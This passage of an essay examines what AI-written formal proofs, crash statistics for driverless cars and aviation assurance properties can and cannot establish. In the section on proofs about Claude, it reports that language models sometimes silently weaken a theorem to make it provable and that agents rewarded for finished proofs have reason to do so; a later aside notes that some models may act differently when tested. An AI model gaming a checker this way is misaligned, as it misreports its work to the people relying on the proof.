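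The few weeks and the 20 person-years are therefore not directly comparable, because the seL4 proof covers everything the specification requires of the code, while a picture decoder that turned every photograph upside down could satisfy the Anthropic theorem. But language models have also reduced the work of proving more demanding properties. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs about the code of Signal, the protocol that encrypts messages in several popular apps. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a current key still cannot read earlier messages. According to a *Wired* report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in a project that took four weeks. These proofs are also limited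 to a test program for one-to-one messaging, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out, and leave out other parts of Signal's code.

### What the proofs show about Claude

Anthropic's project shows that certain programs have a certain property, but not that Claude, which wrote the proofs, behaves as required.

Whether the checker accepts a proof depends only on the proof, not on whether its author was careful, careless or dishonest. Kleppmann thinks this makes proof-writing one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. For the same reason, a valid proof is very weak evidence about its author. Claude could have made thousands of false starts, or ignored its instructions on an unrelated task the same day, and the 239 theorems would still be true. A proof about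 Claude itself would first need a formal specification of Claude's behaviour, which does not yet exist.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken a human expert several months. But language models sometimes misbehave while writing proofs, and the paper warns that they may silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The checker accepts the weaker theorem because it is true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken the theorem when it should report a bug. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by having people guide the writing of the specification. Separate agents write the proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved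 statement.

When Claude changed a library before proving that it doesn't crash, the proof alone cannot show that the library still works as intended, because a version that rejected every file would also satisfy the theorem.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Programmers can run into this problem with even a very simple task. Suppose a company wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers. Call the input A and the output B. The company's specification has one clause:

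if position i comes before position j, then B[i] ≤ B[j].

An AI could satisfy this with a routine that ignores A and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no pairs that could be out of order, so the proof takes one line. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives another example, a routine that always returns [0, 0, 0].

The company might add that B must be as long as A and contain the same values. This excludes both tricks, but if A is [3, 1, 3], the routine may still return [1, 1, 3], which is in order, has the right length, and contains only 1s and 3s. The company must also require every value to occur exactly as many times in B as in A. Mathematicians call such a B a permutation of A. If B must be both in order and a permutation of A, only one output is possible for any list of numbers.

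So the specification now fixes the result, but it still leaves out a great deal about how the routine gets there:

- **Running time.** The routine could try every possible order until it finds the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion orders per second this could take 77 years. If the specification only describes what the routine returns when it finishes, a routine that never finishes satisfies it too.
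- **Memory.** The routine could make a million copies of the list and crash the computer.
- **Leaks.** The routine could send the list to a stranger before returning it. Even if it doesn't, the time it takes may depend on the numbers, so someone who measures that time may learn something about them.

Attackers have used timing leaks to recover secret keys, but proofs about cryptographic software often do not cover them. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) proves that code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, computes the right results and does not stop with an error. Its proofs do not cover leaks, and SymCrypt relies on separate tests of the compiled code to look for them.

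A competent programmer would soon notice if a specification for sorting failed to require that the output contain the original numbers. A missing clause is much harder to notice in less familiar settings, and language models increasingly write the specification as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues (2026). The benchmark included a deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45). A model called Kimina had to translate this claim into Lean, where it should have been impossible to prove. But Kimina's translation made x a natural number, so 3ˣ could be 1, 3, 9 and so on, but never 5. In logic, an "if-then" statement is true whenever its condition is impossible, so the translated claim was a theorem even though its answer was wrong.

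Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5 per cent of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, although only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. Models asked to describe real distributed systems in TLA+, a language for modelling software, scored nearly 100 per cent on grammar but about 46 per cent on agreement with the code. When asked to model one program, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a research paper's appendix. That specification passed every check but had little to do with the program. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

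One way to test a specification is to apply it to a program that ought to fail. The company could have tried its first clause on the routine that returns an empty list. The Google DeepMind researchers tested old versions of Signal that had known security flaws. According to the report Schneier quotes, their system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This result is good evidence that the specification excludes those flaws, though such a test can't reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

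### What a checked proof still relies on

Even with a good specification, whether a proof holds on a real computer depends on what the proof takes as given, which specialists call its trusted base.

| What people must trust | How it can let them down | Usual precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker | A bug makes it accept an invalid proof | Keep it small, and run a second checker written by other people |
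| The model of the processor or programming language | The real one does something different in an unusual case | Compare the model with real machines on many test programs |
| The compiler, if the proof is about source code | It produces machine code that behaves differently | Prove the property of the machine code directly |
| Supporting software, such as the operating system | It fails in a way that the model excludes | Assume as little as possible about it |
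| The formal statement | It differs from what people meant | Have people review it, and try it on faulty programs |
| The hardware | A chip is badly designed, worn out or damaged | Test it physically, and install a spare |

Researchers can choose some of what a proof takes on trust. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports proofs about security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a language designed for verification. These proofs concern the source code, so an error in the unverified compiler could make a guarantee false for the compiled program. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a proof about the machine code of a program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages. This proof does not depend on the compiler that produced the machine code. It also assumes very little about the operating system. Nearly every request to the operating system may fail with any error, and the program must handle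 it.

Proving things about machine code used to be impractical because machine code is long and tedious, but that matters less when a language model writes the proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86, a processor family that is harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. Keles welcomes the approach but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, because people still have to trust detailed models of the processor and of Linux.

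The amount that people have to read can be large. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times the length of the seL4 program. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier experiment in which Claude translated part of an old computer science paper into Lean. More than 60 per cent of the code was definitions, and Lean could not check whether they matched the paper. A careful audit would have taken a great deal of work.

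Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression software zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

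The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside 24 + n bytes of memory. The computer holds this sum in 64 bits, so any total of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps round to a small number. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total comes out as 23. The runtime then sets aside about 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

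The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. It used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part. As in earlier tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a famous correctness proof, testing found bugs in the unverified code but none in the verified code. The proofs held for the code they covered, but they did not protect users from a malicious ZIP file that triggered a bug elsewhere.

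### An older quarrel over the word "proved"

Computer scientists and philosophers debated the limits of such proofs long before language models could write them. In the late 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read it, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that programs require. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) returns to their argument now that AI has greatly increased interest in verification.

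The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised a different objection in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Smith began with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. In Smith's account, anyone who builds a computer system first forms a model of the world, which leaves almost everything out. The specification and the program are both written in terms of that model, and a proof of correctness shows that they agree. It cannot show that the model fits the world in which the finished system acts. Even a flawless proof that the warning system reported an attack whenever its radar signals matched a certain pattern would not have stopped the moon from setting off the alarm.

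*Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), by James Fetzer, another philosopher, distinguishes an algorithm, which is an abstract object like those of mathematics, from a program running on a physical computer. A proof can establish what follows from the rules of an abstract machine, because those rules hold by definition. But the effects of a running program depend on chips, wiring and electricity. People can learn how these behave only by observation, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that nobody could verify the performance of a real computer system by logic alone.

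Ten computer scientists condemned Fetzer's article as irresponsible in a letter to the journal that had published it, and accused him of misrepresenting their field. They thought specialists already knew that their proofs were about models. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989). They agreed that specialists understood the limits, but thought outsiders had often been given a much grander impression of verification.

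The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed a simple microprocessor called VIPER for uses in which a failure could kill people. Its promoters said it came with a proof of correctness. The designers had described VIPER at four levels of detail, from what each instruction should do down to the logic gates, and a complete proof would have linked each level to the next. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge used a proof assistant to link the top two levels but completed only part of the next link. For the gates, the laboratory relied on other methods, including simulation. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn explained that people can prove things about descriptions of a chip, but not about the physical chip or its designers' intentions.

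A review for NASA also found the formal verification incomplete. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the claims about the proof had misled it. The company went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on what "proved" meant.

Fetzer was right that no proof can cover a physical machine, but this is a weak reason to do without proofs, because processors usually follow their instructions correctly for years, and engineers can test them and install spares. Smith's objection is more serious for software, because a mistake in the model or the specification is there from the first day and affects every copy of the program. The bugs in lean-zip came from a wrong assumption about the runtime and from a part that nobody had specified, not from faulty chips.

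Keles argues that people used to give phrases such as "formally verified compiler" the benefit of the doubt because the researchers had reputations to protect and their colleagues examined the work closely. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by perhaps a thousand, which is too much for anyone to examine that closely. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved and what they have trusted without proof, a rule that would have helped Charter Technologies in the VIPER dispute.

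### Software that nobody has specified

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. His argument is mainly economic: for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, so it makes sense to accept the bugs. If AI writes the proofs, they could become cheap enough to be worthwhile. AI also makes proofs more necessary, because people do not want to review all the code it writes. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code with bugs.

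The part of the prediction about how much work proofs would take has come true quickly. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicted that AI would speed up the work perhaps three to ten times over the next few years. By the paper's own formula, a program of 100,000 lines would still have taken 200 person-years. Within a year of Kleppmann's post, Claude had proved its theorems about 123 libraries in a few weeks. The formula is for more demanding proofs, but the Signal and compiler projects suggest that those now take much less work too.

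Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to move to the specification, which critics see as the real obstacle. Most software has no agreed specification, and some may never have one. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can describe exactly what the engine must do, but a good seat depends on taste, custom and who is sitting in it. Even technical components involve choices. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived and what should happen when memory runs out. For many government and banking systems, the people who could answer such questions retired long ago.

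Kleppmann replies that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof, and that AI can help with this too. He considers the risk of losing something in translation manageable. The figures for unfaithful translations suggest that this risk is not yet well managed, at least when nobody checks the result. For a user interface, there may be no settled intention to translate in the first place.

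A proof can be useful without a complete specification. Almost everyone wants software that does not crash or let an attacker take over the computer, whatever the software is for. SafeJIT proves a property chosen partly because it could be stated without the enormous task of describing all of JavaScript. The Anthropic project likewise needed no agreement on what each library was for. Proofs of such general properties could well become routine, as could fuller proofs for compression, encryption and compilers, where people have already written detailed standards. A payroll system proved not to crash could still pay people the wrong amount, unless someone who understands the pay rules has written them down correctly.

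## Driverless cars: what can be learned from miles driven

The rules of a payroll system could be written down, but no company has a complete specification for city driving, which involves double-parked vans, hand signals and people who step into the road without looking. Makers of driverless cars can prove things about parts of the software, but they mostly learn how the whole car behaves by driving it. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a driverless taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to learn a great deal about ordinary crashes but not yet much about deaths. Despite the company's experience on the road, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

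### How many miles without a death

Suppose a system has the same probability r of failing on every trial, and the trials do not influence each other. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly e⁻ʳⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so rn = 2.996, and r ≈ 3/n.

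If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound. The office robot's 2,000 trials without touching anyone therefore support the claim that it fails in no more than about one in 670 encounters.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to cars. Road deaths in the United States ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 3/n to equal that rate, the cars must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If there is one death, the same confidence requires 435 million miles in total, and if there are two, 578 million. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, takes about 8.8 billion miles, because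 that precision requires nearly 100 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that a company cannot show by test-driving alone that its cars are safe before it releases them to the public.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had already argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not show that aircraft software was reliable enough. Software that could bring down an airliner is supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. Some engineers hoped to avoid this problem by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and using the majority result. If their failures were unrelated, two versions would almost never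 fail together. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and Butler and Finelli argued that measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the rare failure itself.

Cars are easier to verify than airliners. At 30 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3 million hours, which is about 300 times the rate the aviation target allows. A large fleet can collect that much experience in a few years, but it does so while carrying passengers, so the public is exposed to the risk before the evidence is available.

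### What the sum takes for granted

The 3/n rule treats every mile driven as a fair sample of the miles that the claim is about. The software and the roads therefore have to stay the same, and what happens on one mile must not affect the next. (The system must also behave as it would if nobody were testing it, which is safe to assume for a car but not for some language models.)

Driverless software changes many times in 275 million miles. If a company spreads those miles evenly over ten releases, the newest release has driven 27.5 million of them. Even with no deaths in those miles, the company can rule out only rates above 11 deaths per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate. It can count the older miles as well if it has some reason other than the mileage to believe that the updates made nothing worse.

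Moving to a new city has a similar effect. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that seriously injured or killed anyone. Waymo lists this as 100 per cent below the human benchmark of 0.22 such crashes per million miles. But the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 divided by 8.6 million, or 0.35 per million miles, so the Atlanta record by itself does not rule out a rate worse than that of human drivers. Waymo's low rates elsewhere make a worse rate unlikely, if Atlanta's streets are like those of the other cities. The argument would be much weaker for Minneapolis, because none of the five cities in Waymo's data gets much snow.

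Failures are not independent when one cause affects many cars at once. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one handles an unusual junction wrongly, the others probably will too. Some conditions also occur rarely, however many cars are on the road. If a problem arises only during a city's first snowfall of the winter, a fleet that drives 275 million miles there in one year encounters those conditions only once.

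### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers compare its crashes with those of human drivers and publish the results online, most recently for the period up to June 2026. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Reduction (95 per cent interval) |
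|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95 per cent (85 to 99) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 per cent (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 per cent (79 to 85) |

The intervals allow only for chance in the number of Waymo crashes, not for errors in the human benchmark, which is harder to get right. To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers take police records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of these are never reported to the police. They don't make this correction for the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer in those rows than they are.

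More than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes come from San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. An error in the San Francisco benchmark would therefore affect the overall result more than an error in any other city's. But even if the true human rate in San Francisco were half the benchmark, Waymo would still have had about 76 per cent fewer injury crashes overall than expected.

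Researchers outside Waymo have also found reductions in crashes, though smaller ones for some kinds of crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample there was small.

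Those results depend heavily on judgement. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a ramp. The IIHS researchers therefore reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and kept the 22 per cent for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

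The comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo causes between other vehicles without being hit itself. A television station in Arizona found at least one such crash, Boing Boing (2025) reported. Waymo excludes these cases because police records also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. This keeps the comparison even but understates the harm on both sides. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and old cars. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car may want a different comparison. Insurance data partly address this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.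 Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on that research, so the findings are not fully independent either.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same areas, at least on city streets without snow.

### What the miles say about deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

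Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but not without a death. Reyes Law, an American law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026 and finds no proof that a Waymo caused any of them. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another vehicle died (Shaban, NBC Bay Area). The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. The third, in Dallas, came after the period that Waymo's figures cover. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the Waymo was not to blame.

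Crashes that were someone else's fault belong in the count, because the human death rate also includes drivers who were not at fault. With two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the 95 per cent upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human figure. This comparison is rough, because the national death rate includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, not vehicles involved. Nothing suggests that Waymo's true rate is as high as the upper bound, and the low rate of serious injuries suggests that it isn't. But the count of deaths alone does not show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

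### Past the school bus

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo driverless car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the children, and along its whole left side. US states require drivers to remain stopped in this situation. A video reached the media, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were by then covering about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it likely that there had been other incidents (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

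NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waiting for school buses and not obstructing them were both reasonable requirements, but an update to a different part of the software had made the car follow the second when it should have followed the first.

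Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on every car between 5 and 17 November. In December the company formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service because it considered the fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

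The fix did not end the incidents. The school district in Austin had documented 23 by January 2026, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then began its own inquiry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one case from 12 January. A Waymo with no passengers stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The law forbids passing the bus whatever the cause, but Waymo's November fix addressed only one cause. It changed how the software weighed two aims, which would not have helped against a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

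In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The total is not public, and the agency has not reached a finding. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

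None of this shows up in Waymo's crash comparison. The faulty release was on the road for about nine weeks and some 18 million miles, under 7 per cent of the total, and no car hit anyone while passing a bus. The fault might not have shown up even in a much longer crash record. Human drivers also break this rule often. In the Austin case, five of them passed the same bus during the same stop. Waymo's cars may well pass stopped buses less often per encounter than human drivers do, and its managers looked at human violation rates before they decided on the recall. But a lower average would not show that the cars meet the requirement, which applies at every stop and exists to protect children who may run into the road without looking.

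### The car that pulled over

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had a far worse failure on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck and ran over her. It stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and published its analysis in January 2024. The software was designed to respond to a collision by either keeping the car where it was or pulling it over to avoid blocking traffic, depending on the type of collision. It had lost track of the woman just before the impact and wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. A camera on the left of the car had her legs in view, but the software did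 not recognise them as part of a person. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped for good only when the software detected that one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others and treated this as a mechanical fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

The car's sensors, motor and brakes worked, and its software carried out the manoeuvre that its designers had chosen for a side impact. Road vehicles have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction. As with the school buses and the robot in the escape route, the harm involved a conflict between stopping and keeping out of the way. San Francisco officials had complained for months about driverless cars that stopped and blocked the street, so Cruise had good reason to want its cars to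 move aside.

In its recall notice the following month, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. At one crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have a 95 per cent chance of driving that far without one. It would have taken 300 million miles to show by driving alone that the rate was lower than that.

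Crash statistics also depend on honest reports. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had misrepresented a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in November 2024 the company admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. Both the Waymo and the IIHS comparisons took their driverless crashes from the federal crash database, which consists of reports that the companies write themselves.

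### Adding other evidence to the miles

Kalra and Paddock calculate as if the company knew nothing about the car except how far it had driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes how its writer and colleagues reworked the problem in a paper held at City, University of London. They asked how much driving adds to whatever confidence the company already had. The writer considers this more realistic because nobody would develop such a car without taking abundant precautions.

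A simplified example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that design reviews, simulations and minor crashes justify 90 per cent confidence that a company's cars cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The remaining 10 per cent is the chance that they cause 2, nearly twice the human rate. Before any driving, the odds in favour of the safer figure are 9 to 1. After m hundred million miles without a death they are

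9 × e⁻⁰·⁵ᵐ / e⁻²ᵐ = 9 × e¹·⁵ᵐ.

For 95 per cent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which they do when m is 0.5. So 50 million miles are enough, compared with 275 million under the 3/n rule. If the earlier evidence justified only 50 per cent confidence, the company would need 196 million miles.

This greatly reduces the miles required, and the reduction is legitimate if the initial 90 per cent confidence is. But a death at the 50-million-mile mark would cut the odds to a quarter of their previous value and bring confidence down to 83 per cent, below its starting level. The required distance also depends on which rates the company considered possible, so a company can shorten the test by assuming that its cars are either excellent or terrible. If the choice were between 1.0 and 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the same 9-to-1 start would require about 750 million miles without a death,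 because driving without a death hardly distinguishes two such similar rates.

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the evidence behind the 90 per cent. Some of that evidence comes from simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, but little evidence about new kinds. Records of human crashes would contain few like Cruise's, if Exponent is right that an attentive driver would not have driven on.

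Less severe crashes are another source of evidence about deaths, because there are many more of them. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would show roughly how many deaths to expect if a fixed share of injury crashes were fatal, but the share does not appear to be fixed. About one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or a death in the human benchmark, compared with one in 61 for Waymo, although the Waymo figure rests on only three crashes. The mix of crashes also differs. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, compared with 169 of 1,024 in the benchmark, and Waymo had 15 crashes at intersections against an expected 404. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have and does not use mileage, finds a pattern consistent with this. These differences seem to favour Waymo, but they mean that researchers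 cannot simply apply the human ratio of deaths to injuries to Waymo's crashes.

### Keeping the evidence in one case

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes how companies should combine such different kinds of evidence. The engineer Philip Koopman was its main author. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance, its software updates and the people who support it, and calls for an independent assessment of that case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address, but it sets no minimum number of miles or acceptable rate of deaths, so the company has to state and defend its own claims.

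Under this approach, a company supports each claim with the kind of evidence that suits it. It might use design analysis to argue that a failed sensor cannot disable the brakes, simulation to argue that the car avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, and test drives to argue that the simulation matches real streets. It then uses road data to check whether the claims hold up in use. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt and the company has to revise the car or the safety case.

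This method would work well for a claim about school buses. Each encounter with a stopped bus, rather than each mile, would naturally count as one trial. If a fleet waits correctly at 10,000 stopped buses in a row, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of three violations per 10,000 encounters, and a large fleet could collect that evidence for each new release. A single violation counts against the claim even if nobody gets hurt. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known incident on the day it happened, but the company did not decide to send out a fix until five weeks later.

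Waymo also has a safety case and says it assesses every new release against acceptance criteria before deployment. The August 2025 release presumably met them. UL 4600 does not prevent this, because its assessors judge whether the argument and evidence are adequate, and they can miss what the company missed. The standard also has no formula for combining a design review, a simulation and 50 million miles into one probability, so someone still has to decide whether the 90 per cent in the example should have been 50. An indicator for Cruise's failure would have been harder to devise than one for school buses, because someone would first have had to imagine a car pulling over with a person underneath it.

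## A runway-alignment network: guarantees about behaviour nobody specified

US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require any aircraft system to perform its intended function and not to introduce an unacceptable hazard, as the agency's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains. The second requirement covers everything the system does, including things nobody thought to forbid, and is particularly hard to meet with a neural network. In July 2026 the FAA published a report in which engineers at GE, the American aerospace manufacturer, worked out how one might meet it for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after landing. The FAA sponsored the research, but the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

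### Three properties

In December 2015 the FAA held a workshop to look for a small set of properties that would justify approving any piece of aircraft equipment. Existing standards prescribe in detail how to develop software, which makes them hard to apply to technology their writers didn't anticipate. The workshop led to an international working group, supported by the FAA and NASA, and to three Overarching Properties. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) recalls that reactions at the first public presentation ranged from furious to eager to start.

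Intent means that the written requirements describe the desired behaviour correctly and completely. Correctness means that the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions, including all known abnormal ones. Innocuity means that any part of the system not required by them has no unacceptable impact. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, in which engineers systematically identify how the system could fail, how serious each failure would be and how the design prevents it.

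Intent corresponds closely to validation and Correctness to verification, but Innocuity corresponds to neither. Holloway's group avoided the words "validation", "verification" and "requirements" because people tend to ignore a definition when they think they already know the term. Holloway gives two reasons for including Innocuity. Manufacturers reuse existing components, which often have features that the new product doesn't need. Designers also create new requirements as they work. If they divide a task between two computers, for example, they need a rule for keeping the clocks synchronized, and that rule may have dangerous side effects that no customer would think of.

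The group assumes, but has not shown, that a product with all three properties is fit to fly. It challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not be approved, and by 2019 nobody had. The office robot that stopped in the middle of an escape route is close to a counterexample. It did what its specification required, so it had Correctness. Innocuity did not apply, because stopping was required behaviour. Intent is less clear. Holloway defines desired behaviour as the needs expressed by stakeholders or identified by the safety assessment and regulations, and nobody had expressed the need to keep the escape route clear. Holloway could reply that a proper safety assessment would have identified that need. But then the three properties are sufficient only if the safety assessment is complete, and they do not cover how well it is done.

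### Three cameras and a small network

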